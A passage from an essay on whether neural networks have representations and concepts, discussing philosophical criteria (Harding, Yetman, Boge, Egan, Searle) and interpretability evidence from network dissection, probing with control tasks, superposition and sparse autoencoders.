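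Such matches are easy to find. The same numbers fit three villages 2, 4 and 9 kilometres from a fourth, but nobody thinks the network represents these villages. For this reason, Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a shared structure gives a state content only if the system exploits that structure in a way that explains its success at some task.

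His example of a state that may meet this condition is the activity of place cells in rats. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can use these links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal while the place-cell network is "offline". If the links did not match the layout of the rat's surroundings, the rat would take wrong turns.

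We would have to show that some later step in the classifier uses the distances. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, requires an operation that exploits the relations between the vehicles. He finds one in transformers, whose attention heads compute how strongly the activations for different words are related. Many networks contain no such operation. In the dog classifier, the later layers may respond to the dog unit without comparing the pattern for dogs with the pattern for wolves. Researchers could then measure the distances, but the network would not use them.

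### Being used, and being used as a representation

A unit can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. If we set all the outgoing weights of the dog unit to zero, an engineer can still tell from its activity whether there is a dog in the picture, but that activity no longer affects the output. In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) lists among the meanings of "representation" anything that plays a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user. In a passage that Yetman quotes, she adds that changing a representation should change behaviour in ways that make sense given its content. If we force the dog unit to be active for a picture of a tractor, the score for "dog" should go up. If the score for "teapot" went up instead, the unit would affect the output, but not in a way that makes sense for a representation of dogs.

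In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls a state a representation has to show that it does the job of a representation and is not just a cause. When a visitor presses a doorbell, a small hammer strikes the bell. The hammer's movement carries information about the visitor and makes the bell ring, but we can explain the ringing without saying that the hammer represents the visitor. Ramsey later complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into "the 'causally relevant to the processing theory of mind'". Duede's "of course" is open to this complaint, because his functional sense of representation requires little more than an effect on behaviour.

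Ramsey is more favourable to structural representations, which work somewhat like maps. Artiga (2026) uses "structuralism" for the view that these differ in kind from detectors, and that they are paradigm cases of representation because a system exploits a structural correspondence to accomplish a task. On this view, the dog unit is a poor candidate if it only responds to dogs and raises a score.

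Yetman defends talk of representations by pointing to robust behaviour. He borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. We could describe the neural events separately for each route, but saying that the squirrel represents the feeder's location explains all of them. Similarly, the dog unit may be active for dogs in snow, dogs seen from behind and dogs half hidden by a sofa, although the pixels have little in common. Saying that the unit detects dogs gives one explanation where we would otherwise need many.

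This is a real advantage, but Ramsey could answer that it only makes the classifier a better detector. The doorbell hammer also works for tall and short visitors, in any weather. A state looks more like a stand-in for a dog if the system can use it when no dog is in view, for example to plan a route around the neighbour's garden. Nothing in the classifier's description suggests that it can do this.

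### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns some of these ideas into tests for language models. In one of her hypothetical examples, Google's language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To find out whether the researcher is right, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb.

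Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for a particular input.

Harding uses "pattern" to mean all the activations that a task's inputs produce at a given point in the network. A single activation is informative only when compared with others, just as we can't interpret one flash of a signal lamp without knowing what other flashes would have meant.

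To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the property from the activations, then check it on new inputs. A simple probe for the dog unit assigns a probability of 0.9 to a dog when the unit is active and 0.1 when it is not. Its average error on the thousand photographs, measured as cross-entropy, is 0.47 bits. No probe's average error can be lower than the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a dog that remains once the unit's activity is known, so the unit carries at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

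To test whether a network uses information about a property, researchers reduce that information in the activations, change as little else as possible, and see whether the output gets worse. They don't know how the later layers read the information, so Harding proposes reducing what is available to every successful probe, not just one. On her account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks, which usually but not always harms performance.

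*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies the ideas of information, use and misrepresentation to a small network whose task involves checking whether two faces show the same expression. In one variant, part of the network processes two different inputs as if they were the same. The paper calls it natural to describe this as misrepresentation, and suggests that it may help explain why the network then gives the wrong answer. So even a very simple network can misrepresent, provided we take its inputs to stand for faces.

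Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She also lets the researcher specify the task. This is convenient for experiments, but it means her tests can't be used to determine whether the network has a task independent of what people want from it.

### Whether error has to be possible

Yetman accepts something close to Harding's first two criteria but drops the third. On his account, a state of a system represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. He says these conditions are sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary.

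He rejects the idea that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Somebody who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost. A driver whose map is correct only about the highways will do as well as anyone while she stays on them. So whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its own purposes, because tests of use already involve switching a model's internal representations of true and false to see what happens.

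Yetman is probably right that we can recognise a representation without first finding an error. But the possibility of error also helps to determine what a state represents. The dog unit may meet all four of his conditions both for dogs and for dogs-or-wolves, since the network's behaviour is equally robust under either description. The unit's response to a wolf is an error only if the unit represents dogs alone. Yetman could allow both contents, but then we can't use the unit's content to explain why the network misclassified the wolf.

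Yetman also disagrees with Harding about tasks. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, so he thinks it would be odd to say she has one representation for the trip from the station to the shopping centre and another for the trip back. Boge also asks whether something works across a range of tasks when he distinguishes concepts from their proxies.

### Memorised answers and Poldrack's argument

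The claim that networks have representations is interesting partly because something else might explain what they do. The main alternative Yetman considers is a look-up table, which stores each input with its output. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 gives no answer for 13 × 12, but someone who can multiply can work it out. Yetman cites experiments in which language models handled inputs absent from their training data, and concludes that look-up tables are an implausible explanation in those cases.

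Somebody could reply that networks retrieve stored answers by approximate matching. Suppose a program that translates English into French has stored the pairs of neighbouring letters in "kitten" with the translation "chaton". Given the unfamiliar word "kitty", it matches the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" and answers "chaton". Yetman thinks the stored letter patterns are representations, so approximate retrieval is not really an alternative to representation. They may be, but they represent spelling rather than young cats. The example therefore weakens the case against representations without settling what the representations are about.

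Poldrack makes the stronger claim that any system which behaves intelligently in the world must contain representations. He starts with a greyscale photograph of his cat, which has about 1.5 million pixels, each with one of 256 grey levels. The number of possible images of this size has about 3.7 million digits, so no system could store an answer for each. This is an example of the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible cases grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Poldrack concludes that a successful system must have internal states with systematic causal, informational and structural relations to the world. He thinks such states meet Ramsey's demand, at least under some philosophical accounts.

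The argument works well against pure memorisation, but the conclusion about representations goes further. A program that averages the grey levels in a photograph and answers "day" if the result is high can also handle all these images. Its only relevant internal state is a number that rises with daylight. If this number is a representation in Poldrack's sense, his conclusion holds, but systems much simpler than intelligent ones also have representations. If it is not, avoiding the curse of dimensionality does not by itself require representations, and he would need to show that intelligent behaviour requires something the averaging program lacks.

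### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan questions whether there is a special relation of representing for scientists to discover, as many of these tests assume. In her view, a computational theory of vision describes which mathematical function a mechanism computes. She calls the claim that the mechanism represents edges a "gloss" that connects the computation to the ability we wanted to explain. She accepts that the internal states which do the representing are real, but thinks researchers choose their everyday content partly for practical reasons.

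The theory would state the dog unit's weights and bias and the function it computes together with the earlier layers, while "dog" would be the gloss. The gloss is not arbitrary, since "teapot" would be useless for explaining how the classifier sorts photographs. But if an engineer moved the network to a world where identical pictures came from robot toys, the function would stay the same and a different gloss might suit it better.

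This fits Boge's observation that one autoencoder could process either pixels or atoms in a crystal. But it doesn't support a contrast between networks and brains, because Egan says the same about brains. Someone who accepts her view can still ask whether "dog" is a good gloss for a unit, and the tests of information and use help answer that. On her view, though, there is no further fact about whether the unit really represents dogs.

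### The objection from consciousness

John Searle and Uriah Kriegel, among others, have argued that even unconscious thoughts are about things only because of some connection to consciousness. If they are right, and present networks are not conscious, then no present network represents anything. Boge calls this a reasonable position without fully endorsing it.

Searle's reason, roughly, is that we always think of a thing under some aspect. We may want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle thinks conscious thought settles which aspect is involved, but facts about nerve cells and behaviour can't. The dog unit shows why somebody might believe this, since neither information nor behaviour settled whether it stood for dogs or dogs-or-wolves.

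Boge adds that conscious images sometimes help explain how we reason. If we imagine a triangle and vary the lengths of its sides, we may come to see that its angles must add up to a constant, without being able to put the reason fully into words.

The usual reply is that cognitive science relies on representations that never become conscious. Yetman gives cognitive maps, feature detectors and parse trees as the standard cases. Most people can't report how they work out the grammar of a sentence, but psychologists explain this ability by saying that the brain represents nouns and verbs. Harding likewise restricts her claims to representations in parts of a system, rather than what a person thinks.

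Searle would answer that such explanations only treat the brain as if it had those representations. That answer is consistent, but it leaves networks no worse off than the parts of the brain that analyse grammar. The objection may still show that networks do not think about dogs in the way people do. It is a weaker argument that nothing in them represents dogs in the sense psychologists use. It also applies less to dogs than to triangles, since sorting photographs does not obviously require imagining anything.

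### Who supplies the meaning

Boge reports a different objection from Rodney Brooks, who built robots that moved around without a detailed internal model of their surroundings. Brooks argued in 1991 that what is inside AI systems lacks semantic content. Boge also cites Brooks to support his own worry that an interpretation may not reveal a meaning that was already there.

A rock gets warmer in the sun, so it carries information about temperature just as a thermometer does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* considers the natural way to distinguish them, which is that the thermometer, unlike the rock, has the function of representing temperature. It then asks whether the thermometer represents temperature in its own right or only for somebody who reads it. A thermometer gets its function from its makers and users, so Brooks has a good case that it represents temperature only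 for somebody who reads it.

The dog unit is a harder case. Nobody designed it to respond to dogs, or even knew it existed until an engineer looked for it. Its role in the network came from training, and it would have the same effect on the output if nobody had ever interpreted it. A network might therefore have representations that no one can identify, so opacity, the subject of *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks 2025), is a separate matter. Still, people chose the photographs, the labels and the measure of error. Brooks could say that the unit's being about dogs depends on interpreters, even though its position in the network does not.

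The difficulty is worse for language models, many of which learn from text alone. A unit that responds to talk of dogs may represent only the word "dog". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually answers them convincingly. But it has never seen a coconut, and they argue that it cannot connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

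One reply is that the octopus's states carry indirect information, since people use the word "coconut" because there are coconuts. Williams objects that people often talk about things that are absent, past, future or fictional. Another reply is that the octopus may have states whose structure matches that of the real world. Williams thinks this match could be a by-product, because if the relations between words mirror the relations between things, a model that tracks only words will match the things as well. To show that the model represents the things, we would have to show that its match with them, and not just with the words, explains its success at some task. He takes seriously the possibility that some text-only models meet this condition.

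Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more optimistic. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) summarises their argument that language models can acquire functions that involve the world, so that things outside the text determine whether their representations are correct. Harding adds that, on their view, later tuning encourages models to perform such functions. If people reward a model for saying truthfully how many legs a dog has, then facts about dogs help determine which of its states training keeps. This works only to the extent that the people giving the rewards are right about dogs, so it depends on human judgement, as the labelled photographs did.

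### What a concept needs beyond a representation

Even if the dog unit represents dogs, it may not be a concept of a dog. Boge uses a modest notion of a concept, because a very demanding one would rule out networks by definition.

He takes part of it from Elisabeth Camp, who requires that a thinker be able to recombine representations systematically. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to have separate representations of the other two dogs and of the two roles, and to combine them in different ways. Camp also requires that a thinker be able to use a concept when the thing it represents is absent, as animals do when they find a new route to distant food.

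Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels base their account on Alex, a parrot that Irene Pepperberg tested on colours, shapes and numbers. Alex could say in what respect two objects were the same or different, even if he had never seen them before. Newen and Bartels conclude that nobody can have a concept on its own. To have the concept of red, Alex also needs concepts of at least one contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square, which he can combine with the colours.

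The dog unit can't meet these requirements by itself. At a minimum, the classifier would also need a state for another kind of animal, say cats, and states for two properties such as sitting and running. It would have to combine these states, so that it could recognise a running cat even if all the cats in its training photographs were sitting. It would also need to use its dog representation when there was no dog in the picture, which ordinary classification doesn't require.

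Millière reports that some networks can learn to recombine familiar elements in new ways without built-in rules for doing so. But according to Millière, they separate an element from the role it plays only to a degree. By contrast, somebody who understands "Rex bit Max", where Rex has the role of the biter, can swap the two dogs without changing what biting means.

Concepts must also be open to revision. Andy Clark wrote in 1993 that a system with concepts can adapt its whole way of solving problems to a new kind of case, not just apply old knowledge to new examples. Boge stresses that people enrich a concept by connecting it with others. For example, a biology student may start with the vague idea that epigenetics has something to do with genetics, and gradually link it to diabetes and antibiotics.

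Boge doubts that networks can do this, mainly because training usually minimises a single measure of error, which he thinks is not enough to produce such flexible links. He doesn't put much weight on their fixed number of connections, since brains are finite too. His main reason looks weak for language models. Harding notes that they go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that people use them for tasks nobody explicitly trained them for. It is less clear whether they revise anything. A language model given the definition of a new word can use it correctly for the rest of a conversation, but its parameters stay the same, so it will need the definition again in the next conversation.

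### Functional concept proxies

Boge compares a functional concept proxy to a person who votes for an absent colleague at a meeting but doesn't take over the rest of the colleague's job. His definition concerns a set of tasks, T, and something in a system, x. In substance, x is a functional concept proxy relative to T if and only if

1. in every task in T, x fulfils all the causal roles that y fulfils, and
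2. in some task outside T, x does not do so,

where y is any mental representation that is relatively stable and revisable, and that we posit to explain certain cognitive phenomena and the behavioural successes of the creature that has it.

For instance, a person's concept of a dog may lead her to say "dog" when she sees one and to expect it to respond to "sit". If T consists only of naming the animals in ordinary photographs, the dog unit may well do what her concept does. But if we then ask which of the animals would obey a command, and the unit doesn't help answer that, it is a proxy and not a concept.

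Boge thinks networks are special because they can develop functional concept proxies themselves. A referee asked him whether a linear regression model with a term for socio-economic status would have a proxy for that status. He answered that it presumably would, but only because somebody put it in by hand. He gave the same answer about whether an automatic door with an electric eye would have a proxy for the concept of a person. If the door learned by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards), he thought it might even develop proxies that nobody had designed, although we would need evidence for this.

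These answers show how permissive the definition is. A doorman who recognises a person may open the door, say good morning and remember her face. The electric eye only opens the door, so it fulfils all the roles of the doorman's concept only if we limit the task to opening the door. With a narrow enough task, almost any sensor that triggers something has a proxy for a concept. An impressive network then differs from an automatic door mainly in how many tasks T contains, and also in where its proxy came from.

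The second condition distinguishes a proxy from a concept by requiring that x fail to play the concept's role in some task. But somebody who mistakes a wolf for a dog still has the concept of a dog, so a few errors don't show that a network has only a proxy. Boge therefore looks for particular kinds of failure, such as missing links to related concepts or links to things without any meaning. Whether a network fails in these ways is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks.

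The notion is therefore reasonably stable as a position about concepts, though it would stop being useful for a network that passed every test we could think of. People who define concepts by their causal roles would have no reason left to deny that such a network had them, but those who tie concepts to consciousness would still deny it.

The notion is less helpful on whether networks have representations, because the definition requires x only to do what a mental representation does, not to represent anything. Boge says proxies could literally be just patterns in the values that the network's functions take. A supporter of Harding could accept that the dog unit is a proxy and add that it represents dogs because it carries information, the network uses this information, and the unit can go wrong. A supporter of Brooks could accept that the unit is a proxy but deny that it means anything.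 Boge leaves room for both views and expects that attributing real concepts to networks will become much more defensible as they begin to take in several kinds of input, such as images together with text.

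## Evidence from reading a network's activations

The information test is the easiest of Harding's three criteria to apply. Researchers run a network on many inputs, record the activations, and look for ones that match things people have words for. Matches are common, in single units and in patterns across whole layers, so the hard part is deciding how much evidence of representation a match provides.

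### Matching units to labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced a systematic way to find matches between units and visual concepts in networks that process images. Because these networks use the same weights at every position, each unit produces a map of activations, rather than a single number, that shows where in an image it responds.

To check the answer, Bau and colleagues needed pictures in which people had marked what is where, so they merged several collections into one covering 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

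They scored each unit as follows:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every picture.
2. Choose a threshold that only the highest 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its picture and highlight the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both highlighted and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are highlighted, labelled or both.

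The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose a small collection has a million pixels, of which 8,000 show dogs. A unit highlights 5,000 pixels, and 2,600 of them show dogs. Its score for "dog" is

2,600 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 2,600) = 0.25.

A perfect match would score 1. Highlighting 5,000 pixels at random would score about 0.003, because only about 40 of them would fall on dogs. A unit reaches the 0.04 cut-off if 500 of its 5,000 pixels fall on dogs. That is far above chance but still lenient, because nine-tenths of the highlighted pixels can miss.

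Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the units of AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. The raters looked at 15 pictures with a unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. They accepted descriptions written by people in an earlier study for 194 of the 256 units (76 per cent) in the last layer studied and 57 of the 96 in the first. Raters found the automatic labels descriptive for 71 per cent of these interpretable units in the last layer, but for only 37 per cent in the first, where the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures.

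Some units match concepts that nobody included in the training labels. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labels included airfields and hangars but not aeroplanes. One of the 512 units in a late layer responded mainly to aeroplanes. On a separate collection of photographs, the researchers could tell aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, by checking only whether the unit's highest activation passed a threshold.

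### Whether single units are special

Perhaps any mixture of units would match some concept or other. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating the activations of a layer. With only two units, one for dogs with activation d and one for cars with activation c, a rotation could replace them with

(d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2.

Neither new number responds to dogs alone, but together they keep all the information, as the sum and difference of SciNet's two quantities would have. If we adjust the next layer's weights so that it recovers d and c, the network's output stays the same for every picture.

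When the researchers applied a random rotation to AlexNet's 256 units, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. So the matches depend on which directions we examine, and training had lined up some concepts with individual units.

The network classifies images almost as accurately without this alignment, however. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet's later layers on rotated activations and reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent without the rotation. The rotated layer carries the same information about dogs and cars as the original. If carrying information about something were enough to represent it, the two layers would represent the same things, even though the original layer's units match our words much better.

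### Learning a concept without storing it in a unit

Freiesleben (2023) draws a similar distinction in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, but he doubts that they store them in single units. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and only if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He says he means scientific representation, but neither requirement involves what researchers use the part for, so his criteria are closer to Harding's tests of information and use.

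His evidence that networks learn concepts comes partly from transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a network trained on one task to another task with little new data. This would hardly work if the network had learned only accidental features of the photographs it was first trained on. But tiny changes to images can fool networks without fooling people, which suggests that networks also rely on features for which we have no concept.

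Freiesleben raises several objections to the idea that networks store concepts in single units. Even the best-matching units in *Network Dissection* overlap with their concepts by only about 30 per cent, and nobody explains why 4 per cent should be enough for a unit to count as a detector. In ResNet, the network with the most matched concepts, only a small fraction of units pass this cut-off, and up to 37 of them match "aeroplane". Other researchers found that training units to respond less selectively to particular classes can even improve a network's performance.

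The method itself limits the overlap score, which weakens the complaint that overlap is low. A unit highlights only half a per cent of all pixels. If dogs covered 50,000 of the million pixels in the example above, a unit whose 5,000 highlighted pixels all showed dogs would score only 5,000/50,000, or 0.10. The aeroplane unit from 2020 scored 0.09, although it was fairly good at detecting which photographs showed an aeroplane.

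The 37 aeroplane units provide a better argument. If so many units respond to aeroplanes, it is misleading to say that the network stores the concept in one of them, though it could still store the concept in all of them together. Freiesleben also cites evidence that removing matched units does little harm, but in the 2020 study, removing the 20 units that mattered most for a kind of scene reduced accuracy on that kind of scene to near chance.

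### What a matched unit detects

In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Räz (2022) asks instead how we know that we have given a unit the right label, even if it matches the labelled pixels well.

Network dissection gives a unit the best label from a fixed list. Räz compares this to van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation we have thought of may still be false because we may not have thought of the true one. One AlexNet unit shows how this might happen with labels. The method labelled it "chequered", while people who looked at the same pictures described it as responding to windows. If the list had contained neither word, the method would have given the unit a third label or none.

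A longer list of pictures would not remove the difficulty. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning. The pictures give us only part of an extension, and many meanings fit that part. For example, a region that contains an aeroplane also contains a tube with wings. Räz takes this problem from Quine, who argued that we can't determine what a word in an unfamiliar language refers to just from the situations that prompt people to use it.

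The wolf that activated the dog unit raises the same problem, since the unit could stand for dogs or for dogs-or-wolves. New pictures can help rule out some of these alternatives. For example, we could show the network a tube with wings that is not an aeroplane. But we could never rule out every alternative description this way.

Further training can also suggest that a unit's label was too specific. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and trained it further to recognise places. One unit that had responded to white dogs became a waterfall detector. Of the 117 units whose label changed, only 13 switched to a similar type of object, while 96 kept a similar shape, texture or colour. The first unit's weights changed during the further training, so this doesn't prove that it had been responding to white texture all along, but it does make the label "white dog" look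 less secure.

Räz recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting the concepts on which they agree. This helps if the methods fail for different reasons. It helps less for telling tubes from aeroplanes if the methods all use ordinary photographs, because the two appear together in them.

### More features than units

Some units, called polysemantic, are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022, such units can arise when a layer stores more features than it has units. The layer can do this if each feature has a direction, a pattern across many units, instead of its own unit.

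Here is how two units could hold three features. We give each feature a pair of numbers, arranged so that the three directions are as far apart as possible:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| piano | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If a picture shows only a dog, the activations are 1 and 0. A later layer calculates how strongly each feature is present by multiplying each activation by the feature's corresponding number in the table, adding the products, and replacing negative sums with zero. The results are 1 for "dog" and 0 for "car" and "piano".

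If the picture shows a dog and a car, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The same calculation now gives 0.5 for "dog", 0.5 for "car" and 0 for "piano", which is weaker but still usable. If all three things appear, however, the activations cancel to 0 and 0, as if the picture were empty. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time. That condition seems plausible for language, where most words and topics are absent from any given sentence.

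Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, distinguish polysemantic units from superposition, which concerns a whole layer. The rotated dog and car units are both polysemantic, although there are only two features for two units.

If the hypothesis is right, it explains how Freiesleben could be right about single units even though networks have states that match human concepts. It also means that researchers must search among the infinitely many directions in a layer.

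### Probes and arbitrary labels

Researchers can use a probe to find a direction for a concept they have already chosen. In one method, which Freiesleben and Räz both discuss, they collect pictures that show the concept, such as a basketball, and pictures that do not. They then fit a linear probe that separates the two groups by their activations, and treat the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's direction. But Freiesleben notes that if the basketballs were the only orange things in the pictures, the direction might stand for orange instead.

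A probe can also succeed because of what it has learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by comparing a real task with a meaningless one. The real task was to read the grammatical category of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random category that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. If "kettle" was given category 17, the right answer was always 17. Nothing about English could help a probe with this, so it had to memorise each word's category.

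They called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity. A linear probe has no hidden layer, while the others in this table have one.

| Probe | Real categories (% correct) | Arbitrary categories (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on grammar, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on arbitrary answers. In finding the word on which another word depends grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the arbitrary answers (93.0 per cent) than on the real ones (92.3 per cent).

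The choice of measure can also change which layer seems to contain the grammar. For the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second gave higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, and that this helps it memorise.

Some papers dispute the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that this one is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same category, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations can't encode arbitrary labels. Its own probing method scored 74 per cent on such labels and would have ranked as the least selective, although the paper's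 other tests suggested the opposite.

This second objection raises a problem for the information test. ELMo's activations largely reveal which word it is processing. Each word has a fixed category in the control task, so anything that reveals the word "kettle" also reveals its category. ELMo's activations therefore have mutual information with categories that Hewitt and Liang made up after its training had ended, yet nobody would say that ELMo represents those categories. A control can show that a real property is easier to read off than an arbitrary one, but it doesn't show that the network represents the real property.

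Recent work uses stricter controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from two language models as they reason step by step. The probes predict whether copying a state into another run of the model will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the control shuffles the correct labels among states from the same position.

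All 50 probes did better than their controls. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above an unsuccessful one, where guessing gives 0.5. On average, the probes beat their controls by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. This is good evidence that the probes detect something besides position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity (a large advantage over controls) to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That goes a little too far, because a selective probe for basketballs might be detecting the color orange instead.

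### Sparse autoencoders and networks with random weights

Probes find only what researchers look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without a list of concepts. It is a small network that breaks a layer's activations, x, into a sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + z₃·d₃ + …

The d's are directions that the autoencoder learns and then keeps fixed. The z's give the strength of each feature for a particular input. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping most of the z's at zero. For the two units that held dogs, cars and pianos, an ideal autoencoder would learn the three directions in the table and turn the activations 1 and 0 into "dog: 1, car: 0, piano: 0".

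Real autoencoders are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 73,728 features on a layer of the language model Gemma 2, 32 times the number of activations in that layer. Some features in earlier autoencoders responded to DNA sequences or legal terms. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to images and describes its results as testable hypotheses.

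There are so many features that researchers usually have another language model interpret them. It reads passages that activate a feature and describes what the feature stands for. A model then uses the description to identify passages in which the words that activate the feature are correctly marked. If it succeeds, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model has learned nothing and can't predict text. But in many settings, particularly with larger models, its features had interpretability scores similar to the trained model's. As a check, the team fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that the same word produced a different input every time. The scores then fell almost to chance.

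This is probably because text already consists of many rare, recognisable items, and a random network can pass some of this structure on. If "serendipitous" always enters the network as the same string of numbers, it will tend to produce similar activations, which an autoencoder can find. The resulting feature has a good description and carries real information about the text. But no training shaped it, so it has no content according to theories that base content on a learned function.

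Trained and random models did differ in the variety of words their features responded to. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider variety, which suggests that they were more abstract, while most features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single symbol in the input, so the input contains less ready-made structure for a random network to pass on.

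Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values. In another, they did the same with the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third, they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These autoencoders did nearly as well on standard tests as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts.

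The comparison is less damaging than the word "random" suggests, because even a direction that could move only a limited distance could get up to 36 per cent of its squared length from training. The team's other experiment seems more serious. They created artificial activations in 100 dimensions by adding together known features, about 20 at a time from a set of 3,200. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. Four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent.

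The fourth type recovered almost all the features when they were all equally common, so the task was possible. But an autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations well using the wrong features. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare against, and the superposition hypothesis may be wrong that such a list exists.

### Strong signals and weak ones

The methods may also overlook features that the network has learned well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input. The easy one needed only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one was highly non-linear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in the activations, and the hard one for about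 5 per cent.

Variance measures how much activations change from input to input, and researchers often treat it as a sign of importance. But it can be a poor guide to a signal's effect on the output, because later weights can amplify a weak signal or shrink a strong one. In the "exclusive or" network, for example, multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the activation's variance a hundredfold without changing the output.

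Principal component analysis, a common technique, finds the directions in which activations vary most. In this network, the leading directions separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature but barely by the hard one. A researcher who looked only at those directions would miss half of what the network does.

Other methods compare networks by checking which inputs produce similar activations in each. By these measures, a network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to each other.

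Networks tend to learn easy features first, which is part of the explanation. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in the original experiments. Another part is that a non-linear feature can be computed in several ways. The researchers' own example is "exclusive or". The counting network has the same hidden activations for the two settings in which only one switch is up, while the difference network has the same hidden activations for "both down" and "both up". Comparing these patterns of similarity would show that the two networks have little in common, although they give the same answers.

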